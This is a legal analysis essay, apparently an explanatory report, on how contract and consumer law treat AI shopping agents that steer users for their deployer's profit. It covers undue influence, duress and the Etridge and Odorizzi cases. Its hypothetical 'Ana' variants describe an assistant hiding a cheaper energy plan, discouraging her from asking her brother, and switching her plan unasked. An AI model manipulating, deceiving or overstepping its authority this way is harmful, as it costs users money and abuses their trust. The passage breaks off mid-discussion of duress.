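# Undue Influence by AI Agents: How Contract and Consumer Law Treat Systems That Steer Users for the Deploying Company's Benefit

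## When an AI agent serves the company that runs it: the situation and the legal terms

Contract law, consumer law and AI policy all bear on undue influence by AI agents. An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and advises a consumer or acts for them, for example by comparing offers, negotiating or buying. The deployer is the company that offers the agent to consumers and profits from its use. Some deployers earn more when the consumer takes the worse deal, and the consumer may have confided in the agent for months before choosing. Private law has long let people escape agreements that someone obtained by dominating them or abusing their trust, and consumer statutes ban several kinds of unfair pressure. Judges and legislators developed most of these rules with human persuaders in mind, and it is disputed how well the rules apply to a company that persuades through software.

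"Agent" and "deployer" also have legal meanings. A legal agent is a person or company with authority to bind someone else, and normally owes them loyalty. An AI agent has no legal personality, and calling it an agent does not by itself impose a duty on anyone. The EU's AI Act applies "deployer" to anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity, whether or not consumers interact with it.

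### What the agents do and who runs them

Meta opened its agent, Muse, to the public on 8 September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent within six weeks. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase exceeds $200. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can fill in forms, negotiate and lower a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it makes unprompted suggestions based on details the user mentioned only once.

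OpenAI's rival product, Dots, sits inside ChatGPT. A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that in early December OpenAI extended Dots from a $100-a-month plan to a $20 one, and to the UK and much of Europe. The first household example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a dot that detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

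Whether a shopping agent helps consumers depends largely on who runs it. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), thinks these agents could spare people the usual sales tricks, such as "trending now" labels and prices ending in 99 cents. Lauren Willis, another law professor, doubts that consumers can win a technological contest against businesses. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents get more data, trust and access than older tools, and carry less responsibility.

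The deployer may be a seller. For example, an energy company's chat assistant sells that company's plans, as most customers will expect. Meta wants more such agents. In *Meta's Muse AI*, Sunny K S quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing a network in which a shopper's agent talks to a business's agent instead of visiting the business's website.

A marketplace can run an agent across all its sellers, as Bloomberg Law reports Amazon and Alibaba are preparing to do. Shoppers may assume the agent is neutral, although the marketplace may earn more from some sellers than from others. AI companies such as OpenAI and Meta build the underlying model and offer the agent as a general assistant. That assistant may already have information about a person's work, family and health when it first recommends a product.

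Independent providers neither sell the goods nor run the marketplace. One example is the startup Instinct, which Forlini lists among the competitors of Dots and Muse. These providers can still have a conflict of interest if their income comes from commissions. They also need access to other companies' shops. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent, Comet, from shopping on Amazon for its users. It alleges that Comet poses as a human and enters customer accounts without Amazon's permission. Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, told Bloomberg Law that consumers should take note of Amazon's "aggressive resistance" to tools that help them understand a complicated marketplace. If marketplaces can block outside agents, more shoppers will have to rely on the marketplaces' own agents.

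### How the deployer earns

Commissions create the most direct conflict between deployer and user. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while most people use the agent for free. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Meta would pursue "monetization somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", which Sunny K S connects with the cost of computing and the amount of shopping already under way.

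How much such a fee sets Meta's interests against its users' depends on its design. A flat fee, equal for every merchant, gives the deployer a reason to want a sale but little reason to prefer one purchase over another. A percentage fee makes more expensive items more profitable for the deployer. At 5 percent, a $400 television brings in $20 and a $200 one brings in $10. If only some merchants pay, or some pay more, the deployer gains by sending shoppers to them. Percentage fees and unequal fees therefore reward steering, which means moving a consumer toward an option because it pays the deployer, not because it suits the consumer.

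A company's incentive to steer users is not evidence that its agent does so. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes what is supposedly Muse's hidden instruction file for shopping. The file reached the public second hand through Profound, a firm that sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands. Profound cautions that Meta may have changed the file since. The first instruction is to save the shopper money. Later instructions are to discard items priced far above or below the normal range and to fill the top five places with well-known merchants.

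Under those rules, a shopper might not see a very cheap offer from an obscure seller, for reasons unrelated to Meta's income. The shopper would see the same list, with a more expensive product at the top, if Meta's income were the reason, so anyone who alleges steering has to show what produced the list.

Advertising serves the company that runs the agent indirectly, because advertisers pay for a chance to be seen. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by late October. Advertisers' bids help decide which ad comes first, and the choice may also draw on a user's past chats and stored memories if personalization is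 on, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

The same page says that ads do not affect the answers. They appear below the reply with a label and run on separate systems. They appear only on the Free and Go plans, whereas Dots start at the Plus plan, so the OpenAI product that buys things currently carries no ads. Meta likewise says that Muse has no advertising, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* notes, and that the company keeps users' conversations away from its ad systems.

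The companies made these commitments themselves, and a user cannot check from the chat window whether they are being kept. The commitments may also allow other arrangements. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that answers will always remain independent, and in the same passage announces further ad formats and "buying models".

A deployer that charges a subscription gains when people stay subscribed longer than they need to, even though subscriptions look like the cleanest arrangement because the user pays. An agent that talks like a friend may make it harder to leave. A flat monthly price also rewards the deployer for doing less work per task. OpenAI has called Dots "compute-heavy" and now routes some of their tasks to models that use less computing power, though Forlini also reports OpenAI's statement that the newest models give better results for less. An agent that checks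 three offers when ten were available has not steered the user in the sense defined above, but the user may still overpay.

### Ana's energy plan

To compare the legal questions, this section uses a hypothetical case in which Ana asks a free assistant to help her choose an energy plan. A plan that suits her costs $300 a year, but she ends up on one that costs $420 and gives her nothing extra. The supplier of the more expensive plan pays the deployer a $60 commission for the sign-up, while the cheaper plan's supplier pays nothing. After a year, Ana is $120 worse off, and the commission equals half her loss. The supplier knows that it paid a commission but not how the assistant persuaded her.

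In Variant A, hidden steering, the assistant leaves out the $300 plan and presents the $420 plan to Ana as the best one for her. Nobody hurries her and she is free to refuse, but she has a false impression of the available plans. Asking her to confirm the purchase would not help her much. Stripe, the payments company that handles checkout for Muse, says users approve the total of every purchase in the chat, but Ana could approve a $420 total without learning that the $300 plan exists.

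In Variant B, the assistant pressures Ana. They have exchanged friendly messages for months. She hesitates over the $420 plan and wants to ask her brother first. The assistant replies that there is no time and that her brother does not understand her. She signs up without calling him. The harm comes from the deployer's product using their relationship to cut her off from the one person likely to talk her out of signing up.

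Variant C is a delegated purchase, which the AI agent makes on standing instructions without the consumer choosing the particular deal. Ana has told the assistant to keep her energy costs low. One night it switches her to the $420 plan without offering her a choice or persuading her of anything.

Variant C goes slightly further than Muse as Meta describes it, since Muse asks the user before it buys. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse already carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again if the user authorized them earlier. Meta's executives also told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. A user who does so is in nearly the same position as Ana in Variant C.

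These accounts of Dots and Muse don't show either company doing what Ana's deployer does. The example takes a conflict of interest that real fee structures can create and assumes that the deployer puts its own interest ahead of the user's.

### Two branches of law

Private law governs dealings between one person and another. Under it, Ana would bring the case herself and ask a court to undo her contract or award her money. Consumer-protection statutes govern how businesses treat the public. A regulator enforces them and can stop a practice and seek a fine, often without waiting for a customer to complain. Some of these statutes also let consumers bring their own claims.

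The difference matters to Ana in practice because her energy contract is with the supplier, not the deployer. If a court undoes the contract, the innocent supplier loses a customer and the deployer keeps its $60, unless a separate claim against the deployer succeeds. The $120 a year she overpays is also too little to justify a lawsuit. A regulator can look at the whole pattern. If the same thing happened to 100,000 users, they overpaid by $12 million a year and the deployer collected $6 million. But a fine on its own would not compensate Ana.

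The basic terms come from both branches.

| Term | Branch | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | Private law | Winning agreement through domination or abuse of trust, which lets the influenced party undo the contract |
| Duress | Private law | Winning agreement by an illegitimate threat that leaves no reasonable alternative |
| Unconscionable dealing | Private law | Taking unfair advantage of a person whose special weakness one knows or ought to know |
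| Rescission | Private law | Undoing a contract so that both sides return what they received; lawyers call a contract open to this voidable |
| Duty of loyalty | Mainly private law | A legal duty to act in another's interest and to take no undisclosed benefit; a person under it is a fiduciary |
| Aggressive practice | EU and UK consumer law | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that impairs free choice and leads to a decision the consumer would not otherwise take |
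| Transactional decision | EU and UK consumer law | Any decision on whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay, keep or use a product |
| Average consumer | EU and UK consumer law | The reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person by whose likely reaction courts usually judge a practice |
| Dark pattern | Consumer policy | An interface design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make |

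"Undue influence" has different meanings in contract law and consumer law. The EU and UK consumer statutes define it separately, as one element of an aggressive practice, so a practice may meet the statutory test but fail the private-law one, or the reverse.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) is the EU's general law on unfair selling. The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is not yet law.

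### Four positions and three disputed points

Lawyers and scholars who worry about cases like Ana's have four broad answers:

- Adapt private-law doctrine: courts already set aside bargains that a trusted adviser won by abusing trust, and they could extend the same reasoning to a deployer and its agent.
- Enforce existing consumer law: the bans on unfair, misleading, abusive and aggressive practices cover a company's conduct whatever tool it uses, so regulators need cases more than they need new statutes.
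- Impose a duty of loyalty: the deployer should owe Ana roughly what a lawyer owes a client, which would make the undisclosed $60 a breach even if nobody pressured her.
- Write new rules: legislators should address manipulation and AI agents by name, because the older law leaves gaps that judges and regulators cannot fill.

A writer's views can fit more than one answer. Van Loo told Bloomberg Law that consumers may need "a new legal regime" because they will trust agents that appear to be helpers, a view that fits the call for new rules. He added that the law should ensure these agents truly help, which is close to a duty of loyalty.

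The positions differ on three points. The first is how strong the influence is, since the larger its effect on people's choices, the stronger the case for rewriting contract law rather than relying on old statutes. The second is to whom the law should attribute the influence and the decision when no employee wrote the message, the supplier knew nothing and, in Variant C, Ana chose nothing. The consultant Ceren Canal Aruoba raised the question about the decision with Bloomberg Law, asking whether the reasonable consumer is "still the decision maker". The third is what Ana or a regulator could prove about why the assistant favored the $420 plan, and what a court could then give back.

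## The case for using the doctrine of undue influence

The proposal to adapt private law relies mainly on undue influence, a doctrine that courts developed to protect people who trusted the person persuading them. A claimant who proves undue influence can undo a contract or recover a gift without showing that anyone lied or made a threat. The doctrine comes from the English courts of equity, which supplemented the stricter rules of the common law. Courts in Australia and the United States also apply it.

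### How English courts infer undue influence

The common law of duress originally covered little more than physical violence. Judges in equity also asked how a person had come to intend to sign, and they refused to enforce the transaction if improper persuasion had produced that intention. In the leading modern ruling, *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues, 2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. The ruling distinguished open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, from the abuse of a relationship. Lawyers call open pressure "actual" undue influence, and it now overlaps with duress. In a relationship case, one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it, sometimes without any visible persuasion.

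Claimants in relationship cases can often rely on a presumption, so lawyers call these cases "presumed" undue influence, as opposed to "actual" undue influence. Lord Clyde, one of the five judges, thought these labels illogical because they confuse what happened with how the claimant proved it. The presumption is only a way of proving undue influence. The claimant proves certain background facts, the judge infers from them that the other party abused its influence, and that party loses unless it has a satisfactory answer.

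*Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the classic case, involved no pressure. Allen (2022) recounts how a wealthy young woman joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1870 and came under its rules of poverty and obedience. She gave money and railway stock to its mother superior, left in 1879, and sued in 1885 for £10,171, roughly £1.3 million in 2020 money. The trial judge rejected her claim. She had known the sisterhood's rules from the start, and her brother, a barrister, had advised her.

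The appeal concerned only two gifts of railway stock from 1874. The appeal judges accepted that nobody had pressed her and that the mother superior had not used the gifts for personal gain, but they presumed undue influence anyway. A leading reason was that she had received too little independent advice, and the sisterhood's rules stopped her from seeking any without the mother superior's consent. She still lost because she had waited six years after leaving to ask for her property back.

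One of the judges, Lord Justice Cotton, explained that the court intervenes on grounds of public policy, to prevent the abuse of such relationships, and not because the recipient has committed a wrongful act. Sir Martin Nourse quoted that passage in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) to correct what he called "continuing misconceptions". The passage helps people with complaints about software, because if claimants need not prove a wrongful act, they need not prove that anyone behind the assistant's messages had a guilty mind. But Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion in *Etridge*, wrote that undue influence means that someone has misused influence. English law has authority for both readings, and a deployer would rely on Lord Nicholls's.

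For the presumption to arise, the claimant must show a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation.

Courts conclusively presume influence in a few relationships: parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Everyone else has to prove that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over them. Wives do not automatically qualify for the presumption. A bank does not normally have this kind of influence over its customers, though it can acquire it in exceptional cases. Lord Nicholls declined to draw up a closed list because relationships are "infinitely various". In *Thompson v Foy* (2009), Mr Justice Lewison added that the trust need not concern the management of the claimant's money, so trust of a more personal kind could count.

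Trust alone is not enough, because people constantly deal with those they trust. The transaction must also call for an explanation. A Christmas present to a parent or an agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fee raises no suspicion. Lord Justice Lindley's test in *Allcard* is whether the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. If the gift is small, the claimant has to prove that the other party actually exercised the influence. The greater the disadvantage to the claimant, the more convincing the explanation must be. Claimants outside families and convents can meet both conditions. In an appeal reported by Estates Gazette, a property owner used them to defeat an option that the other side had exercised when he failed to finish a bungalow on time.

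Ana would struggle with the second condition. Plenty of households pay $120 a year more than they need to for energy, out of habit or because they like a brand, so a judge would see little in her contract that needs explaining. The judge would assess only her transaction, so it would not help her that 100,000 other users may have overpaid too. She could point to the $60 commission and ask why else an adviser would recommend a more expensive plan that gave her nothing extra, but the deployer would answer that commissions are common. The purchase would be much harder to explain if the assistant had persuaded her to buy a $15,000 home battery for a rented apartment.

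A claimant who cannot use the presumption may still prove an abuse of trust directly, and silence can amount to abuse. In *Hewett v First Plus Financial Group Plc* (2010), a wife agreed to mortgage her home, largely to pay off her husband's credit card debts, while he hid an affair from her. The Court of Appeal held that he owed her a duty because she trusted him, and that the affair was material to her decision. It did not matter that she had made her own decision. An AI adviser that conceals a cheaper plan and a commission from someone who trusts it has done something similar, though the wife in *Hewett* was putting her family home at risk.

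### How the other side answers the presumption

Once the presumption arises, the party that benefited must show that the claimant exercised a free and informed judgment. It usually does so by proving that she took independent advice first, although courts do not always require it. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton said in 1911, in a passage that Lord Nicholls adopted, that the adviser must be free "from any taint of the relationship" and from any interest in the outcome, and must clearly explain the transaction and its consequences. The adviser need not approve of the transaction, since competent adults may make unwise bargains if they know what they are doing.

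Clear advice does not always rule out undue influence because, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence. For wives who guarantee their husbands' debts, he required the solicitor to meet the wife face to face without her husband, use plain language, explain that she could lose her home, and tell her that the choice is hers alone. He allowed the same solicitor to act for the husband as well, to save costs, as long as no conflict of interest arose.

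By this standard, a line in the chat window suggesting that the user get independent advice would prove very little. A second opinion from another of the deployer's own agents would carry the taint that Fletcher Moulton described. A price comparison from an unconnected service would be better evidence, at least in Variant A, because Ana would learn from it that the $300 plan exists.

In Variant B, the obvious independent adviser is Ana's brother. The judges in *Allcard* disagreed about how much her brother's advice had helped the claimant, but she had at least received some. Ana never called her brother, and the deployer could hardly argue in its defence that she could have done so, because its own product had discouraged her from talking to him.

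### American law and the seven signs of overpersuasion

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law written by the judges, professors and practicing lawyers of the American Law Institute. It is not binding until a court adopts it. Section 177 defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader gives them good reason to assume that the persuader will not act against their welfare. Maine's highest court has adopted this definition, according to Lexplug's *Russo v. Miller*, a summary of a 1989 decision.

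Whether persuasion is unfair depends on the circumstances. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, lists the unfairness of the resulting bargain and the lack of independent advice among the factors courts consider. A small loss therefore only weakens an American claim, whereas in English law it removes a formal precondition for the presumption.

California has a more concrete test, which comes from a case about a schoolteacher. Police arrested Donald Odorizzi in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had just been through questioning and booking and had not slept for 40 hours when his school superintendent and principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that if he didn't resign at once, they would dismiss him and publicize the arrest. He signed a resignation. The charges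 were dismissed in July, but the school district refused to take him back.

The appeal court in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (Fleming, 1966) held that Odorizzi's allegations did not amount to duress, fraud or mistake but did support a claim of undue influence. The ruling let his lawsuit continue without deciding whether his account was true. The court defined undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It combines an unusually susceptible victim with excessive pressure, and a lot of one can make up for less of the other. The victim need not have had a relationship of trust with the persuader. Odorizzi had none, since an employer and an employee discussing the employee's departure each look after their own interests.

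Fleming then listed seven signs that usually accompany excessive pressure, and wrote that persuasion may count as excessive when several occur together. Some of these signs appear in Variant B, where Ana's assistant told her that there was no time and that her brother did not understand her.

| Sign | Variant B |
|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | Absent. Nothing suggests that the assistant chose a bad moment. It would be different if it had raised the plan just after Ana told it about a death in the family. |
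| Completion in an unusual place | Absent. People commonly buy energy plans at home on a phone. |
| Insistence on finishing at once | Present. The assistant says there is no time. |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | Weak. The assistant implies that waiting is a mistake but does not describe any consequence. |
| Several persuaders against one person | Absent. Ana deals with one assistant, however many models run behind it. |
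| No outside adviser for the weaker party | Present. Ana names the person she wants to ask and signs up without asking him. |
| Statements that there is no time to consult financial advisers or lawyers | Present in substance. Her brother is neither, but the statement has the same effect. |

Two signs are clearly present and a third is present in substance. All three concern haste and isolation. They are enough to support an argument, but the facts in the decisions Fleming cited were much stronger. In one, four relatives persuaded a pregnant widow to give up her share of her husband's estate a day or two after his funeral. In another, a real estate broker and four other people arrived at a landowner's house at one in the morning with a commission agreement for her to sign.

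Ana would also have difficulty showing that she was susceptible. Fleming's examples of weakness are age, illness, exhaustion and emotional anguish, and Ana has none of these. She would have to argue that months of friendly conversation had made her dependent, or that the assistant's persuasion was powerful enough to overcome an ordinary adult. Fleming accepted in principle that using extraordinary force against a normal person is as unfair as using ordinary force against a weak one, but noted that few courts had decided cases on that ground.

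Fleming also gave examples of bargains that stand. A woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it because the saleswoman "used all her wiles", and a man who buys desert land after a glowing sales talk cannot rescind when no city grows there. A $420 energy plan is somewhat like the dress, but Variant B differs in how the assistant treated Ana's wish to wait. Fleming thought the school district would have been safe if it had invited Odorizzi to an office during business hours, told him he was free to consult anyone, and let him answer the next day. An assistant that replied "ask your brother and we can come back to this tomorrow" would have been equally safe.

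### When the persuader is not the seller

Even if Ana proves all of this, her contract is with the energy supplier, which did not persuade her of anything. The law protects a contracting party in that position. Under the Restatement's section on duress, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability*, a victim threatened by someone outside the contract can undo it unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave value or relied materially on the deal. Section 177 contains the same rule for undue influence. *Sec 445 By Whom Undue Influence May Be Exerted*, from an older American treatise by William Herbert Page, also states that a third person's influence undoes the transaction if the beneficiary gave nothing of value or had notice of the influence.

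Gifts are easier to recover for this reason. Lawyers call a recipient who gave nothing in return a volunteer. Ridge (2023) writes in *The Liability of Third Party Volunteers for Undue Influence* that volunteers may have to return a gift obtained through someone else's undue influence even if they were not at fault, contrary to a common misconception. The energy supplier is not a volunteer, because it supplies energy in exchange for Ana's money.

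English judges traditionally required proof that the contracting party knew of the misconduct. The House of Lords made an exception for guarantees in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993) and widened it in *Etridge*. A bank is now "put on inquiry" whenever someone guarantees another person's debts for non-commercial reasons. It must then take reasonable steps to make sure the guarantor understands the risk. If it does not, the court treats it as though it knew of any undue influence.

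Ana could argue that her supplier should be on inquiry too, because it was paying the adviser she relied on. But the comparison with a guarantee is weak, because a bank can see that a guarantee is one-sided, whereas Ana gets something for her money. The Lords did not put banks on inquiry when a couple borrows jointly, unless the bank knows that the loan is really for one partner's purposes. A supplier that knows about a commission knows only that the adviser has an incentive. In the example, Ana's supplier would probably keep the contract. Its position would weaken if it had already learned from complaints how the assistant was winning customers, since it would then have reason to know of the undue influence.

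*Russo v. Miller* suggests another argument against the supplier. As Lexplug describes the case, a woman with a known history of psychiatric illness sold land at a grossly inadequate price after undisclosed agents of the buyers unfairly persuaded her, and the court let her undo the sale. If Ana's deployer was acting as the supplier's agent when it recommended the $420 plan, the supplier would have to answer for the deployer's methods. The commission is some evidence of agency, but Lord Nicholls rejected a related argument in *Etridge*, where he concluded that a bank that asked a solicitor to advise a wife did not make the solicitor its agent in giving that advice, because the bank had no control over what the solicitor said.

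None of this protects a company that sells through its own assistant, since the company is then both the persuader and the contracting party. But customers know that such an assistant is there to sell, so they will find it harder to prove that they trusted it to look after their interests. A general assistant from an AI company is more likely to have won that trust, but its users usually contract with someone else.

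### Proposals to extend the doctrine

Legal writers linked undue influence to algorithms before AI agents began making purchases. A post on consumer contracts formed with the help of algorithms warned that powerful companies could use the algorithms to discriminate between customers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018). It named undue influence as one doctrine that might limit the enforcement of such contracts. Natalie Skead, a law professor, discusses the risk that people who rely on an algorithm that seems trustworthy lose some of their autonomy (Faculti, 2021). Skead asks whether the traditional doctrine can adapt to work alongside regulation rather than replace it.

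*The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) examines newer AI services that use data about a person to help that person decide. Private-law scholars worry that these services could also unduly influence the decision. Paterson and Bant note that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, while AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. Because an AI agent is not sentient, it does not fit easily into the role of the domineering relative or priest. The human purposes behind it suggest a better analysis, in which the company exerts the influence through the agent. Whether a company can be said to intend everything its agent does is a separate dispute.

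Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, proposes a much larger change. Keren argues that courts mostly help people who are extremely vulnerable and whose exploiters are close to them. Because digital manipulation exploits psychological weaknesses that all humans share, Keren would apply the doctrine to every form of contractual manipulation, old or new. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz similarly concluded, after experiments on dark patterns, that undue influence is the "most promising existing framework" for curbing these designs, as quoted in a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The reviewer agrees but sees an obstacle in the conventional requirement of a special relationship between the influencer and the victim.

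Similar proposals exist outside the common-law world. Max-EuP's *Undue Influence* (2012), an encyclopedia entry on European private law, says German courts can strike down a guarantee that is grossly out of proportion to the guarantor's means if the creditor exploited a special weakness, such as an emotional tie to the debtor. Some German writers would prefer a general concept of undue influence alongside fraud and duress.

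Some precedent supports the reformers. After *O'Brien* protected wives, the Court of Appeal applied the same principle to a junior employee who had given an unlimited guarantee for her employer's company, secured on her flat. Lord Nicholls approved, remarking that equity "is not past the age of child-bearing". Judges made these extensions without waiting for a statute, but the guarantees put people's homes at risk, which a routine consumer purchase does not.

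### Objections to extending it

In *Undoing Undue Influence*, Boyle (2023) argues that the doctrine's problem is its focus on the victim's mind. Boyle contends that judges bring their own subjective views to assessing vulnerability, and that the doctrine has been losing its usefulness for decades. Boyle therefore proposes dropping vulnerability from the test. Boyle and Keren disagree less than they seem to. If every human is vulnerable, as Keren argues, then vulnerability no longer separates good claims from bad ones, and a court has to look at what the persuader did. A test of conduct would also suit software, because a deployer may give the same instructions to an agent that talks to a million people.

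Ignoring the victim's weakness would also remove the doctrine's main limit. Persuasion is everywhere in commerce, so a court would need some other way to tell an improper sales technique from an effective one. Fleming's seven signs could do this for high-pressure selling, but they do not cover Variant A, in which the assistant calmly leaves out the cheaper plan.

The doctrine's uncertainty is already a problem. Carla Spivack wants to abolish undue influence in the law of wills because, she argues, it fails any standard of clarity, fairness or predictability. Her argument is limited to wills, but suppliers of AI assistants could make the same complaint about contracts. If months of friendly chat were enough to create the required trust, a supplier could not tell which customers had grown attached to their assistants, or which contracts a court might later set aside.

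The House of Lords had the same worry about banks, which might stop lending against family homes if they could not rely on a wife's signature. In *Etridge*, it set out a short list of steps a bank can take to protect itself. A court could in principle do something similar here and protect any supplier that tells the customer plainly what commission it paid. But judges would then be writing disclosure rules for ordinary retail, and they seem unlikely to do that over sums like $120.

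Tjong Tjin Tai (2023), in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, observes that contract law presumes free choice and intervenes against intimidation and unequal information, but allows presentation and sales skill unless they become abusive commercial practices. AI fits these categories badly because it is partly like an assistant to whom a business delegates work and partly a mere technical device. Tjong Tjin Tai suggests that structural influence may need stronger regulation, while traditional sales techniques do not. Deployers have this structural influence because they design the channel through which customers see the market, whereas a saleswoman meets a customer for half an hour. But this distinction supports stronger regulation at least as well as it supports a wider doctrine of undue influence, because a judge in a single case sees one customer and one sale.

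### Whether trust in a machine can count

In the English cases on trust, the claimant trusted another human being. Ana would have to show that she trusted the deployer through its product. That is not a large step, because the House of Lords has accepted that a bank, which is also a company, can in exceptional cases gain this kind of influence over a customer.

The more serious objection is that people constantly rely on machines without the kind of trust that undue influence concerns. A driver relies on a navigation app to be accurate, whereas the doctrine concerns the belief that the other party is looking after one's interests and will not put its own first. Users would be less likely to believe this of an assistant that only answered questions than of an agent that volunteers personal suggestions, as Muse does.

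Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* compares AI systems with the digital platforms that earlier scholars wanted to treat as fiduciaries. Marks argues that the earlier proposal failed because platforms lacked a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and user vulnerability through trust. AI systems marketed as advisors, therapists, agents and companions cultivate all three. Marks is writing about fiduciary duties, but section 177 also describes vulnerability through trust when it refers to a relationship that justifies a person in expecting good treatment.

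The word "justifies" makes the deployer's own conduct important. A company that advertises a personal adviser gives its users a reason to expect loyalty. A clear notice that it earns commission on some plans weakens that reason, and a court might then find that Ana's trust was real but unjustified. English courts look more at whether the trust existed. They are unlikely to add AI assistants to the relationships in which they conclusively presume influence, since many people use an assistant for recipes and train times and do not depend on it. Each claimant would have to prove her own trust. Unlike most people who complain about a human adviser, she would have a full transcript showing what she confided, how often she followed the advice and what the assistant said when she hesitated.

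### Ana's three cases

Variant B fits the doctrine best. Ana can show that she confided in the assistant for months and that it discouraged her when she tried to consult her brother. This gives her a reasonable case that the deployer abused her trust. She probably cannot use the English presumption of undue influence, because the plan is too ordinary to call for explanation, but the transcript may let her prove the abuse directly. If the deployer were also the energy company, she would have a fair chance of rescinding the contract. She would probably fail against a separate supplier that gave value and did not know how the assistant had treated her.

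In Variant A, the missing $300 plan and the undisclosed commission resemble the husband's secret in *Hewett*. But Ana would first have to prove the trust that makes silence improper, and a single request for help with an energy plan is weak evidence of it. Nobody pressed her, so the seven signs do not help. Her more natural complaint is misrepresentation, because the assistant wrongly told her that the $420 plan was the best one for her. She would also face the same obstacle as in Variant B if she tried to undo the supplier contract.

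The doctrine hardly applies to Variant C. Courts examine how a person came to form an intention, and Ana formed none about the plan that the assistant bought overnight. She intended to give the standing instruction, but nobody influenced her to give it. The nearest support is Lord Nicholls's statement in *Etridge* that a husband abuses his influence if his wife trusts him with their finances and he makes a choice for both of them that puts his own interests first. But the wives in that case had signed the documents themselves, and Ana signed nothing. Her better arguments are that an instruction to keep costs low did not authorize a $420 plan, or that the deployer owed her loyalty when it chose the plan.

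## Duress and unconscionable dealing

People who cannot prove that they trusted the other party can still get out of a contract through duress, which depends on a threat, or unconscionable dealing, which depends on a special weakness. The same facts can support both claims as well as one of undue influence, but duress and unconscionable dealing each cover some conduct by AI agents that undue influence does not.

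### What a claimant must prove for duress

For duress, English law requires an illegitimate threat or pressure that caused the claimant to agree, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). If the pressure was economic, the claimant must also have had no reasonable alternative to giving in. Section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts sets a similar test for American courts, requiring an improper threat that induced the agreement and left the victim no reasonable alternative.

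A person under duress can still choose. The High Court of Australia explained in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) that such a person usually weighs the options and submits knowing "only too well" what they are doing.

How much a threat must have contributed to an agreement depends on the kind of threat. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1976), a former company chairman threatened to have the managing director murdered, and the managing director signed a deed buying out the former chairman on generous terms. The trial judge found that he had signed mainly for business reasons, but the Privy Council, a London court that then heard some Australian appeals, set the deed aside. The threats only had to be one of his reasons for signing, and the former chairman had to prove that they had contributed nothing. English courts require economic pressure to have been a significant cause of the agreement. A user who paid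 to save her account, but might have renewed anyway, would have to meet that higher standard.

### Threats to do something lawful

A threat can put strong pressure on someone and still be legitimate. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, use two examples from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In the first, a customer tells a struggling nightclub owner that he will stop coming unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumors about the club instead. Carrying out either threat would cost the club $1,000, and the owner feels the same pressure in both cases. Only the threat of rumors undermines the owner's consent, because the customer is free to stay away but not to slander the club.

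*Times Travel* concerned a threat of the first kind. The claimant, a travel agency, earned almost all its income from selling one airline's tickets to Pakistan. In September 2012, during a dispute over unpaid commission, the airline cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their contract. It had a legal right to do both. To avoid going out of business, the agency signed a new contract and gave up its claims, the largest of which was worth about £1.2 million.

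All five judges agreed that a threat of a lawful act can amount to duress, but that this one did not. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, found only two situations in which English courts had recognized duress of this kind. In one, someone exploits knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative. In the other, someone who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to maneuver the claimant into dropping it. He was reluctant to go further because English law has no general duty of good faith in bargaining and no rule against unequal bargaining power.

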